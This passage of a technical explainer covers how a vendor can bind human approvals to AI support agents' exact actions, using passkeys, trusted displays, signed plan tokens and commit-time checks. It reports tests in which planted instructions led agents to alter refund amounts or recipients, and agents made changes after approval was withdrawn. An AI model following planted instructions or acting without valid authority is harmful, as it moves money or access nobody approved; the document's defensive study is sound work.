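Passkeys rely on WebAuthn, a web standard that lets a site request a signature from a person's device. The signature works only for that site, and anyone with the public key can verify it later. But the device does not show what it signs. Martin's phone prompts him to unlock his passkey for the vendor's site without displaying the challenge, which would look like a random string anyway, so he knows about the role change only from the page.

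If a fault or an intruder made the page show one change but supply the challenge for another, the approver's signature would still be valid. In a mathematical analysis of their design, Kodathala and colleagues could prove that a person had approved a change only by assuming that the page showed the change being signed. Without that assumption, they could prove only that the person's device had signed it. The company should therefore protect the approval page's code as strictly as the gate's rules and prevent the agent's operators from editing it.

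*OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026) proposes a partial remedy. An app on the approver's phone displays the request and signs two digests, one of the change and one of the displayed text. The system that carries out the change recomputes both and refuses the change if either differs. Thallapelly acknowledges that this can't prove that anyone read the text or that the phone's operating system displayed it faithfully. The proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard.

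### Who has to confirm

Martin's approval shows that the customer's company wants the change, but not that the vendor is willing to pay for it. For refunds, the customer's confirmation is weak evidence that the claim is true, because a person making a false claim would also confirm it. In general, a change should require approval from whoever would lose if it were wrong.

| Proposed change | Customer's side confirms | Vendor's staff approve |
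|---|---|---|
| Refund of $310 to the original card | No | No, because it is below the $333 review threshold |
| Refund of $750 to the original card | No | Yes |
| Move from the $400 plan to the $90 plan, month to month | Yes, if she would lose data or features | No |
| The same move with twelve months left | Yes, if she would lose data or features | Yes, because the vendor gives up $3,720 |
| New administrator when the account has another one | Yes, the other administrator | No |
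| New administrator when the account has none left | Yes, the billing contact | Yes, to check the evidence |
| Lasting suspension for suspected fraud | No, but she can respond | Yes |

The suspension is an exception, since a customer suspected of fraud can't have a veto over it.

When a change needs approval from both the customer and a staff reviewer, the gate should request the customer's approval first, to avoid wasting a $4 staff review on a change she doesn't want. Both approvals must refer to the same stored change. If the reviewer agrees to the cheaper plan only from next quarter, the change has a new digest, and the customer has to confirm again.

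### Linking an approval to amount and payee

European banks already have to link some approvals to what they approve. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires strong authentication of a payer to combine at least two of three kinds of proof: something the person knows, something they have and something they are. A breach of one proof must not make the others unreliable. Authentication produces a code that the bank or other payment provider may accept only once.

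For remote electronic payments, Article 5 also requires "dynamic linking". The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and any change to either makes it invalid. The European Banking Authority says the regulation prescribes no technical solution, so the payer's own device does not have to compute the code. A passkey signature over a digest is one way to create the link.

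Article 5 also requires the code for a batch to be specific to the total and the payees, but not to the amount each payee receives. A company that lets a reviewer approve 40 refunds at once can tie the approval to each amount as well by computing the digest from the whole list, including the amounts.

The regulation applies to payment providers, not to a software vendor's internal approvals. It is a good model for them, but amount and payee are too little information for many changes. A $310 refund can go to the right card for the wrong invoice, and a role change has neither an amount nor a payee. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, a simulated approver let through 20% of bad requests when shown only the payee and amount, and 6% when shown the full change. The approver missed some differences at rates the researchers had assumed.

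### Standards for requesting an approval

Several identity standards can support parts of this exchange. Most build on OAuth, in which a program receives an access token, a credential that grants limited access to another service.

*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470; Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) defines how a service can require stronger or more recent proof of identity. The service refuses a request and specifies which kind of login it requires, or how many seconds may have passed since the last one. The program sends the user to log in again, receives a new token and repeats the request. An online shop could use this for purchases above a certain price. The new token shows that the user was present a moment ago, but it doesn't identify the purchase.

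A different kind of request can carry the missing details. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396; Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) replaces a broad permission such as "make payments" with a structured description, for example of a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant's account. The authorization server, which issues the tokens, prompts the user to consent to exactly these details. A vendor could define its own type of description for refunds, with an invoice and an amount, and another for role changes.

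The program that makes the request supplies the details, so the gate has to fill them in from the stored change. The standard also provides no general method for deciding whether one request covers more than another, so the vendor has to write that comparison. The draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) would let a service refuse a request that has too little detail and report what is missing.

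A third standard, CIBA, reaches a person on a separate device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the device on which someone uses a service from the one on which she logs in and consents. The service contacts the identity provider directly, not through her browser. Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow* explains that the service can also send a short message that appears on both devices, to show her that they belong to the same transaction. This helps a customer who confirms her own request, but Martin can't see the customer's screen, so he needs the full details. A CIBA request can include them in the format of RFC 9396. The service then receives an access token, not Martin's signature over the details, so a company that wants a signature has to collect it separately.

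### Step-up and elicitation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which has its own "step-up" procedure. According to MCP's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026, the server refuses a call when the agent's token lacks a permission and lists the required permissions. The agent's software then requests a new token with both the old and the new permissions and tries again.

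This procedure widens what the agent may do, possibly for many later calls, but it doesn't approve any particular change or establish that a person is present. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) points out that RFC 9470 is missing from the protocol's list of standards, so a server has no standard way to demand a fresh login. An agent that responded to such a demand by requesting more permissions would make the problem worse. WorkOS sells login software and so has a commercial interest in this gap, but the protocol's own list confirms the omission.

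MCP's other relevant feature is elicitation, which lets a server request input from the user during a tool call. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two modes. In form mode, the question and the answer both pass through the software that runs the agent, so an approval given this way has the same weakness as a "yes" in the chat. In URL mode, the user opens a web page outside that software. The software must show her the full address, get her consent before opening it and not read what she enters on the page. The vendor could use such a page for its trusted display and the passkey.

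In URL mode, the agent's software reports "accept" when the user agrees to open the page, before she has seen the change, so the gate must wait for the result from the page itself. The server must also verify who opened the page, because the link may have reached someone else. URL mode suits a customer who confirms her own plan change. Martin isn't in the customer's chat, so the gate has to contact him directly.

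The protocol also forbids servers from using URL mode for their own login. WorkOS considers confirmation from a user who has already logged in to be different, but notes that the specification doesn't clearly distinguish the two.

### Approvers who see the change itself

Kodathala and colleagues measured how much the source of the displayed text matters. They asked 15 current language models from nine vendors to approve or refuse 34 requests, of which 23 were bad and 11 were harmless but had some unusual feature. The models saw each request either as the agent described it or on a trusted display.

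| Model as approver | Bad requests caught from the agent's description | Bad requests caught from the trusted display | Harmless requests refused from the trusted display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 37% | 100% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max Prime | 26% | 96% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13% | 90% | 0% |
| All 15 models | 30% | 98% | 16% |

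The best model caught about half of the bad requests when it read the agent's description, while the worst caught 90% when it read the trusted display. Better models can't close this gap, because a false description may contain nothing suspicious. In the test, a bad request and a harmless one had identical descriptions, so no approver reading only the descriptions could have told them apart.

When the models saw only the description, they refused no harmless requests. With the trusted display, they refused 16%, partly because many of the messages and files the researchers wrote contained placeholder text that only this display showed. Of the 103 refusals, 88 cited the placeholder text, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. A company can expect a milder version of this problem whenever a display shows raw codes or unfamiliar field names.

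Whether to show the approver the agent's own explanation is a harder choice. The trusted display included it in a box marked as untrusted. Removing the box made almost no difference to the language models, but a large difference to a simulated approver that believed the agent whenever its text was visible. In replays of a public test of planted instructions, this approver let through 54% of the bad requests with the full trusted display and 5% once the explanation was removed from it. The gate should therefore leave the explanation out, or at least hide it until the approver asks for it.

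The study's approvers were language models or simple simulations with assumed error rates, and it had no human subjects. The increase from 30% to 98% therefore doesn't predict how well a human refund reviewer would perform. It also doesn't establish that a model counts as a second party for separation of duties.

Using a second device made no measurable difference. The researchers compared approval on a phone with a trusted confirmation on the machine that ran the agent, and the results matched in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and approver. The other three differed because only the phone version offered a standing approval for similar requests. But similar results were inevitable, because no experiment compromised the display on the agent's machine. A phone is worth requiring where that machine might be compromised, as when an agent runs on the approver's own computer. The vendor's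 support agent runs on a server, so a reviewer using her desk computer is already on a separate machine.

### Cost and delay

The computing time is negligible. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, pausing a change took 3.5 milliseconds and verifying the passkey approval took 3.4 milliseconds, not counting network delays. If a reviewer takes ten seconds to unlock a passkey, that adds 11 cents to the cost of a $4 review.

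False refusals can cost much more. Suppose a reviewer caught 98% of wrong refunds instead of 30%. With 2% of refunds wrong, the smallest refund worth reviewing would fall from $667 to $204. If she also refused 2% of the good requests, at a loss of $100 each, the threshold would be about $304. If she refused 16% of them, it would exceed $1,000, and most of the benefit of the better display would be gone. Ordinary requests should cause fewer false refusals than near misses, but the calculation is a good reason to test the display on real requests before relying on it.

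Requiring customers to confirm a change causes delays that the vendor can't control. If 200 customers a month have to confirm a move to the $90 plan and 5% forget, ten keep paying $310 a month too much. The vendor can reduce the harm by sending a reminder and applying the lower price from the day of the original request.

For staff, a trusted display and a click can meet both conditions without a passkey, as long as the agent can't reach the internal system where they click. A passkey protects against someone else using the reviewer's open session and leaves a signature that others can check. That is clearly worthwhile for administrator roles, bank details and approval rules. For a $400 refund, the 11 cents matter less than the work of registering reviewers and replacing lost phones. The checks for replacing a phone have to be as strict as those for registering one, since a weak recovery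 procedure would let a thief become an approver. Registering a second passkey in advance avoids many recoveries.

The European Commission makes a similar trade-off between convenience and assurance. Payment providers may skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30, as long as the payments since the last strong authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Payers can also keep a list of trusted recipients. They need strong authentication to change the list, but providers may skip it for payments to recipients on the list.

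Standing approvals of this kind save time but can multiply a mistake. In one scenario that Kodathala and colleagues simulated, offering them lowered the share of bad requests that got past a fairly attentive approver from 20% to zero, but raised it from 30% to 70% for a careless approver, because one careless approval also covered later requests. A company that offers standing approvals for small refunds should make them expire quickly and cap the total, and should not offer them for role changes.

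## Binding an approval to a plan

Martin's passkey approval covers one change, but the customer asked for three. The vendor therefore has to decide how much a single approval should cover.

### Too much or too little

The broadest option is to approve a tool. An approver who tells the system to always allow the refund tool has agreed to the $310 refund, but also to a $3,100 refund on somebody else's invoice. Approving a session mainly limits how long the approval lasts. If the agent opens an attachment with a planted instruction ten minutes later, the approval still covers a call made because of that instruction. Approving a general purpose, such as "sort out this customer's billing", is meant to be narrower, but ordinary code can't determine whether a call serves that purpose. A language model would have to judge, and a planted instruction could mislead that model too.

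Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, similarly objects to roles because an agent with a role always holds all of the role's authority, even while someone is manipulating the agent.

Approving every call separately avoids these problems but keeps reviewers from seeing how the calls affect each other. Many billing systems automatically credit the unused days when a customer moves to a cheaper plan. If one reviewer approves the $310 refund and another approves the plan change early in the month, the customer may get almost $310 twice, and neither reviewer could tell from their own request. The order of the calls can also matter, because if the agent obtained the administrator role first, the customer could answer any later request that needs an administrator's approval.

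### One token for three changes

A plan-bound token is a signed, expiring permission that is valid only for the steps of one approved plan. The agent proposes the three changes together, and the gate looks up the facts, collects the decisions and issues the token.

```
TOKEN 7f3a     Account 4417     Policy version 58
Agent          support-2 (must prove that it holds its key)
Expires        12 March, 18:00
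Order          1, 2, 3; stop if a step fails
Limits         each step once; refunds of at most 310.00 USD in total

1. Change plan from "400 monthly" to "90 monthly" today,
   with no credit for unused days
   Only if:    the account is still on "400 monthly"
   Decided by: rule P-4 (month to month, no loss of data)

2. Refund 310.00 USD on invoice 2093 to the original card
   Only if:    step 1 is done and the invoice has no earlier refund
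   Decided by: rule R-2 (under 333.00 USD)

3. Grant the administrator role to user 118
   Only if:    Martin is still an administrator
   Decided by: Martin, with his passkey

Signed by the policy gate
```

The plan change comes first because it is easy to reverse. If it fails, the vendor has not yet issued a refund that it would have to recover.

Reviewers can approve the steps of a plan separately. Martin's page shows all three steps, but he decides only about the role. If he refuses or is away, the gate can issue a token for the first two steps alone. But some decisions depend on what else is in the plan. If a reviewer agrees to give up $3,720 on a plan change because the customer is getting no refund, the approval they sign should include both the $3,720 and the absence of a refund.

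Each of the remaining fields prevents a particular failure.

| Field | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Approver | A refund reviewer approves a role that only the customer's company may grant. |
| Agent | Another agent gets a copy of the token and uses it. |
| Order | The agent pays the refund and skips the plan change. |
| Limits | Several permitted refunds add up to more than anyone agreed to. |
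| Preconditions | A colleague refunded the invoice an hour ago, and the agent refunds it again. |
| Policy version | The vendor tightens its rules at noon, and the executor still follows the morning's rules. |
| Expiry | Someone finds the token a month later and grants the role. |
| Number of uses | The agent repeats the refund. |

To build the token, the gate writes each step in a canonical form, so that the same change always produces the same characters. For example, the fields have a fixed order and amounts have two decimal places. The gate then computes a digest of each step and signs the digests together with the token's other fields, using a key that the agent never holds.

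For longer plans, Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, built a prototype that links the steps in a chain. With H as the function that computes a digest, a simplified version for three steps is

*h*₃ = H(step 3, end marker)
*h*₂ = H(step 2, *h*₃)
*h*₁ = H(step 1, *h*₂)

The signature covers only *h*₁ and the number of steps. Changing step 3 changes *h*₃, and with it *h*₂ and *h*₁, which invalidates the signature. Swapping two steps or appending a fourth also invalidates it. The chain also lets the gate release the steps one at a time, each after the previous one has succeeded.

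Now suppose the agent submits the refund with one argument changed. (The digests here are shortened and invented.)

```
Approved   refund  310.00 USD   invoice 2093   original card   5b0e...
Received   refund 3100.00 USD   invoice 2093   original card   e27c...
Result     refused; no money moved; step 2 stays open until 18:00
```

The agent can still submit the correct refund before the token expires. A request to grant the role to user 181 instead of 118 would fail in the same way, even though a tired reviewer might miss the difference.

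Weng and colleagues tested this kind of change in 85 cases. The agent had to make a payment or transfer with approved arguments despite a planted instruction to use the same tool with a different amount or recipient. Without protection, GPT-4o-mini used the attacker's arguments in every case and DeepSeek-Chat in 52% of cases. GPT-5 Reasoning did so in only 9%, mainly because it rarely produced a usable call. Of the 12 usable calls it made, eight contained the attacker's arguments. With signed arguments, the rate was zero for all three models, which is expected when the gate compares each call with a fixed value.

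The results on task completion are more useful. On 30 simulated office tasks without an attack, an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed five without the signed plan and four with it. When its files contained planted instructions, it completed one without the plan and four with it. These differences are too small to show much about how far the plan reduces completed work, and the tasks were much more open-ended than refunds.

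The token restricts the agent's actions but not what it says. In another test, a planted instruction counted as successful if the agent merely mentioned a certain hotel, and the signed plan didn't prevent the mention.

### Exact values or bounds

An exact approval permits one refund, while an approval for "at most $310" permits 31,000, one for each amount in whole cents. The limit keeps the vendor from paying more than the approved sum, but the customer could still receive only $31 and a message that her case is closed. If the agent may also choose among her last 12 invoices, the approval permits 372,000 refunds, some of which would distort the accounts for months unrelated to the mistake.

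A digest only shows whether two texts are identical, so it can't enforce a bound. The token has to contain the bound, and the gate has to compare the proposed value with it. In the prototype by Weng and colleagues, a step can combine fixed arguments with open ones that must meet a condition, such as appearing on a list of permitted values. For a refund, the invoice and card could be fixed and the amount open.

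Some amounts change between approval and execution, for example when the vendor converts a refund into euros at the day's rate. A formula is often better than a bound here, because the gate can calculate the converted amount itself and refuse any other. If only a bound will work, the approver should see the largest change it permits, and the gate should apply the review threshold to that figure.

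The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a specification for purchases by AI agents, uses both approaches. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a mandate is a signed authorisation. With a closed mandate, the user approves one finished checkout, and a digest ties the approval to the version the shop signed. With an open mandate, the user approves limits in advance. The agent later signs the exact purchase with its own key, which is identified in the open mandate, and the shop checks the purchase against the limits.

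To stop an agent from making several purchases under one open mandate, AP2 forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. AP2 relies on the shopping agent to follow this rule, although the specification elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker. A vendor that adopts open approvals should therefore count the uses in its own gate.

### Facts nobody knows at approval

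The agent can look up most unknown facts before it proposes a plan, since reading an invoice changes nothing. But some facts don't exist yet. If the vendor also wants to take $20 off the customer's first $90 invoice, the agent's plan needs the number of an invoice that the plan change will create.

The plan can then declare a permitted source for each sensitive argument, as in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026). It can require the value to appear literally in the user's text or to come word for word from the output of a named tool. It can also allow a value that the agent worked out from such output, or any reasonable value. These last two options give the agent too much freedom over amounts, users and roles. The invoice number should come word for word from the result of the plan change.

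This design doesn't check an argument that has no declared source, so its instructions stress that the planner must declare one for every sensitive field. A gate should be stricter and refuse any call that contains such an argument. The right source can also contain a wrong value. For example, a billing record may include a note that the customer typed, so the plan should name the exact field as well as the tool.

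Another option is to approve a plan with conditional branches. In *SPA* (2026), the agent plans before it acts, and the plan can include conditions on values that become known later, such as whether a status is "pending" or "queued". The vendor's plan could continue if the account runs from month to month and go to a reviewer if it has an annual commitment. When a step requires interpreting text, SPA uses a separate language model with no tools and no memory of the plan. A planted instruction can still distort that model's answer, so the answer should never trigger a branch that moves more money or grants more access.

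### When the plan changes midway

Suppose step 1 fails because a salesperson signed the customer up for a year that morning. The agent might then try to give her a credit and leave her subscription unchanged, which may be sensible, but nobody approved it. The gate should stop the plan and treat the credit as part of a new plan with a new digest. The approver should see the completed steps alongside the proposed ones, because they may judge a $310 credit differently if the customer has already received a $310 refund.

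Martin doesn't need to approve the role step again if it is unchanged, his approval hasn't expired and the gate hasn't already used that approval. He signed the digest of the role step, which doesn't depend on the subscription price. If his decision had depended on the steps that changed, the gate would have to request his approval again.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* describes a planner that can write new steps during execution as long as they use only tools from an allowed list. This works well for reading records, but a planner that is allowed to use a refund tool could also issue refunds that nobody approved. New steps that affect money or access should need approval even when they use tools already on the list.

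Stopping a plan doesn't undo its earlier steps, so an agent that often stops partway leaves customers with partly corrected accounts. The company should add branches to the plan for common interruptions, so that the approval also covers what the agent does when one occurs.

### Handing a step to another agent

The support agent may pass the refund to a billing agent, which should receive permission only for step 2. Macaroons, a credential format that Google researchers presented in 2014, let the support agent limit the permission this way without getting a new credential from the issuer. The holder of a macaroon can add a restriction, such as "only invoice 2093", before passing it on. Each restriction becomes part of a chained checksum, so the next holder can add more restrictions but can't remove any.

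Coetzee proposes rules for doing this with a chain of signed tokens. An amount limit may fall but not rise, a list of permitted items may lose entries but not gain them, and the new token may not expire later than the old one. Each handover also reduces the number of further handovers allowed by one. The gate must check the whole chain. Suppose the support agent's token caps refunds at $310 and the billing agent's token contains no amount limit. A gate that reads only the last token would find no cap, but under Coetzee's rules the $310 cap still applies.

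If the support agent gives two billing agents tokens for step 2, neither token exceeds the original, but together the agents could refund $620, which is more than the original allows. The gate therefore has to count every use of either token against the original.

### When two changes look the same

A canonical form can fail by producing different texts for the same change, in which case the gate rejects a legitimate request and somebody has to find out why. It can also fail by producing the same text for two different changes, so that an approval for one also covers the other.

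Numbers are a common cause. Software that stores numbers in the most common floating-point format turns 9007199254740993 into 9007199254740992, so two customers' account numbers could become the same. Coetzee's draft therefore rejects whole numbers of that size and requires amounts of money to be text.

Repeated fields are another danger. If a call contains the amount twice, once as 310 and once as 3100, some programs keep the first value and others the last. The gate may then approve $310 while the billing system pays $3,100. The draft requires the gate to reject such a call rather than repair it.

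The order of invoices in a list may not matter, so a gate can reasonably ignore it. But if the gate treats the list as a set, duplicates disappear and two $90 credits look like one. Weng and colleagues therefore ignore order when comparing such lists but keep the number of times each item appears.

Two programs can easily compute different digests of the same data. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026) proposes tokens called Agentic JWTs, which contain a digest of an agent's prompt, tools and settings. The text requires a standard canonical form, but the sample code uses a Python function that by default inserts spaces the standard leaves out. A program that follows the text and one that copies the code would therefore compute different digests for the same agent, and a legitimate request would be refused. Coetzee calls a mismatch between the digest's issuer and its verifier a full bypass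 of authorisation, and requires both to use the same code and test it against an independent program. The executor should also carry out the stored canonical step and never reread the agent's original message.

The gate needs to compare refunds differently for spending limits than for digests. Chen treats a refund split into five smaller ones as the same exposure, so splitting it doesn't get around the limit. That works for a running total, but a digest must distinguish the two cases because someone who approved one refund of $310 didn't approve five of $62.

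### When a standing approval is defensible

With a standing approval, an approver reviews and approves a pattern of changes once, and matching changes then go through without another request. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* calls this a persistent trust grant and describes it as useful for routine operations. AWS recommends limiting each grant to a specific command, form of arguments or resource, and keeping it auditable and revocable. It advises against wildcard grants, which cover all future operations of one type whatever their arguments.

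Suppose a fault in the vendor's checkout charges some customers twice for the $400 plan. Each refund exceeds the $333 review threshold, and until engineers fix the fault, nobody knows who will be affected next. A finance reviewer could approve refunds of exactly $400, to the original card, when the billing system shows two payments on the invoice. The approval could end after seven days or 50 refunds, whichever comes first.

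At $4 a review and a catch rate of 60%, reviewing a $400 refund pays only if more than about 1.7% of such refunds are wrong. The gate itself checks for the double payment, so the true rate may be well below that. Fifty separate reviews would cost $200, and if the pattern were completely wrong, the vendor would lose at most $20,000. If the affected customers were already known, the reviewer should approve a list of exact refunds instead of a pattern.

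AWS classes financial transactions as higher-risk operations, which should either be ineligible for standing approval or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. The seven-day limit sets that interval. These refunds should also count towards the cumulative limits and be subject to random review. Role changes remain unsuitable for standing approval because each gives power to a different person, and the decision depends on who that person is.

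### Related designs and whether anyone uses them

Transaction tokens, an extension of OAuth, are the closest of these designs to becoming an internet standard. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a signed token that lasts for minutes or less and accompanies one request through a company's internal services. The token can protect details of the original call, so a service at the end of the chain can check that nobody has altered the refund amount. But the same token authorises every call in the chain, and it contains no list of approved steps. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would extend the design to AI agents without a new type of token.

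| Design | What it binds | What it leaves open for the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Macaroons | A credential to restrictions that holders can only add to | The vendor has to define every restriction |
| Transaction tokens | One request to its user, its context and selected details | Which steps may follow, and in what order |
| AP2 mandates | A purchase and its payment to an exact checkout or to limits | Refunds, roles and handing a mandate to another agent |
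| Chen's capability tokens | One action to a maximum risk charge, a policy version and the data behind the decision | How several actions fit together |
| Agentic JWT | An agent's configuration to a workflow, its completed steps and the chain of agents | The arguments of the call, such as the amount |
| SPT-Txn | One tool call to its exact arguments and target | The order of several calls |
| Signed plans of Weng and colleagues | A sequence of calls to fixed arguments or conditions | Tasks whose steps nobody can list in advance |

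Agentic JWT would stop an agent from skipping an approval step but not from refunding $3,100 in the refund step. SPT-Txn would stop that refund but not the skipped step. Chen's tokens add a useful check to both, because they become invalid if the data behind the decision has changed since the gate assessed it.

Agentic JWT, SPT-Txn and Raut's proposal are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF publishes many of the internet's standards, but an individual draft has no official standing there. Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. Coetzee's July 2026 version corrects two substantive errors in the previous one, which had confused an existing OAuth standard with the transaction token proposal.

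The main transaction token document has progressed further, because it belongs to the IETF's OAuth working group. By August 2026 the group had reached consensus on it, but it was still a draft. The IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026) reports an implementation running as a public demonstration. *SoK*, by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), found no widely adopted reference implementation of AP2 in early 2026. Goswami and Coetzee mention reference implementations of their drafts, while Chen and Weng and colleagues report experiments with prototypes. None of this shows that a company relies on such tokens to control refunds or administrator roles.

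The vendor can do this without waiting for a standard if its own gate and executor share a database. The gate stores the approved plan there and gives the agent only a reference number. The executor then retrieves the plan and makes the same comparisons. A signed token is worthwhile when the executor can't reach that database or belongs to another company, or when an outsider needs proof of what the approver agreed to.

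## Checking again at execution and acting only once

A token can go out of date between the time the gate issues it and the time the executor uses it. Suppose Martin approves the administrator role at noon, but a billing outage delays the customer's plan until five o'clock. Before then, Martin may withdraw his approval because he learns she is leaving the company. A colleague at the vendor may refund invoice 2093 by hand, or Martin may lose his own administrator role. In each case, the token's signature is still valid, it doesn't expire until six, and every digest still matches.

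The token lists the facts to recheck, but that helps only if the gate rechecks all of them late enough. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a test in which an agent session read a protected file and requested approval to overwrite it. While the request was waiting, another session got its own approval and saved a newer version. The system then released the earlier approval, which nobody had withdrawn. It checked the user, path, operation type and permissions, but not whether the file had changed, and it overwrote the newer version. This was a single run, but the code had no check that could have prevented the same result in other runs.

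### Five conditions at the moment of the change

Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes a late check called commit-time authorization in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, first posted in July. Five conditions must hold when a change "commits", or becomes permanent.

| Condition | For the administrator role |
|---|---|
| A live grant | Martin's approval has neither expired nor been withdrawn |
| Current facts | Martin is still an administrator, and user 118 still has an account |
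| Finished dependencies | The plan change and the refund are done |
| An exact match | The request is for the administrator role and for user 118 |
| A permitted path | Plan 7f3a is still active, and no newer plan has replaced it |

It is easy to forget to check whether a request is still on the permitted path. If the vendor cancels the plan and the agent proposes another, a leftover request from the old plan should fail even if all the facts it relies on are still true.

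One complete approval is enough. If Martin withdraws his approval but another administrator has separately approved the same role for the same user, the change can go ahead on the other administrator's authority.

### Why parts of two approvals don't add up

All five conditions have to hold for the same approval. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a support ticket, but the same mistake can happen with a refund.

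Suppose Ana and Ben are refund reviewers, and the billing system increases an invoice's version number whenever the invoice changes. Ana approves a $350 refund when the invoice is at version 7. The customer then receives a $100 credit for the same complaint, which moves the invoice to version 8. Ben approves the refund at version 8, then notices the credit and withdraws his approval.

| | Still live? | Given for the current version? |
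|---|---|---|
| Ana's approval | Yes | No |
| Ben's approval | No | Yes |

A gate that checks the conditions separately finds that Ana's approval is live and Ben's is for the current version. It pays the $350, although nobody who knows about the credit still agrees to the refund. Checking the signatures doesn't help, because both approvals are genuine.

If the gate checks each condition separately, it can allow an action even when no single approval meets all the conditions. It should require one approval that meets them all, which means each piece of evidence has to name the approval it belongs to. Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the separate checks are unsafe and that the stricter rule works if the services supplying the facts report them correctly and never reuse an approval's identifier. Evidence from different approvals was combined only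 in cases built for the study, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in real systems.

### The check and the change in one step

If the check runs one second before the change, Martin can still withdraw during that second. Santos-Grueiro tested several checks in a set-up where one service held the approvals and another held the record to be changed. Each combination gave the same result in all 15 runs.

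| Check | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change made | Change made |
| Only whether the record has changed | Change made | Change made |
| Approval and record, just before the change | Change refused | Change made |
| Approval reserved for this one change | Change refused | Change refused |

If the approvals and the roles are in the same database, the vendor doesn't need a reservation, because the database can check the approval and grant the role in a single transaction that no other request can interrupt. If Martin withdraws his approval before that transaction, the role change fails, and if he withdraws it afterwards, someone has to reverse the change.

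If approval and execution are handled by separate services, the approval service can issue a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact change. The service that makes the change uses up the reservation in the same step. If the approval is withdrawn, an existing reservation can remain valid until it expires, so the vendor has to choose how long it will tolerate an outdated approval. Very short reservations expire before they can be used. In one test with sixteen simultaneous requests on a desktop computer, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds. On cloud machines, with a separate client process for each request, more than 95% did, as long as the requests concerned different records. The additional checks took less than a millisecond on average.

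When all sixteen requests concerned the same record, only one succeeded, because it changed the record's version and the others were approved for the old one. That is the right result for sixteen competing refunds, but a check that is too broad can also block a plan's own later steps. In another test, all five models sent two approved changes together, and the first change invalidated the approval for the second. Plan 7f3a would have this problem if its refund depended on the version of the whole account, because the plan change in step 1 alters the account. The refund should depend only on facts relevant to it, such as the current plan and earlier refunds on the invoice.

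*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, proposes a similar check for every tool call. The component that makes the call compares it with the permission and uses up the permission in one indivisible step. The draft's sample procedure also includes the call itself in that step, which is difficult when the call goes to an outside company. The draft has a note on pending patent applications, which is relevant to anyone planning to implement it.

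This limitation affects most refunds, because the money usually moves at a payment provider. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) notes that only the receiving service can close the remaining gap, through a transaction or a conditional update, which changes a record only if it is still in the expected state. *Matoi* (2026) adds that a local withdrawal can't recall a request that has already been sent. Without the provider's help, the vendor should lock the invoice in its own database, check the conditions and send the refund immediately. The lock prevents two refunds through the executor, but staff can still bypass it by using the provider's website, so their refunds should go through the executor as well.

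### What happens without a late check

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for problems that the makers of three agent products had already fixed. In 12, the approval had never covered what the product did. In one of these, the approver saw a command without some of its arguments. In the other five, the approval still applied after a change, such as a new version of an approved script. These five needed a later check, while most of the 12 needed a more exact approval. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, OpenClaw, so the collection shows that both kinds of failure occur in practice but not how common they are.

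A second test used three retail tasks from τ-bench. Santos-Grueiro added an approval that the account's owner could withdraw, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Gemma 4, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the unauthorized change in all three tasks, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full credit because it checks only the final database. The fifth model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, rarely finished a task. The agents could not have known about the withdrawal, so the failure was in the surrounding software. A company that judges its agents by completed tasks wouldn't notice it. When the software checked the approval together with the change, it blocked every unauthorized change.

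The largest test of the agents' own behaviour had 18 tasks on simulated services. The agents' instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the approval or one of these conditions changed. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to check the status. The table shows how often each model completed the task without valid authority, out of 36 runs unless noted.

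| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The better models almost always stopped when they received a notice. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status tool in 34 of 36 runs, but the other models did so in at most half of theirs and gained little from having it. Telling the agent about a withdrawal is therefore better than relying on it to check. A notice can still arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model had sent the change before the notice could reach it.

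In 42 runs with the late check, the agent could still finish the customer's case legitimately after a refusal, for example by completing a missing step. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. The gate should therefore report to the agent which condition failed and whether it can be fixed.

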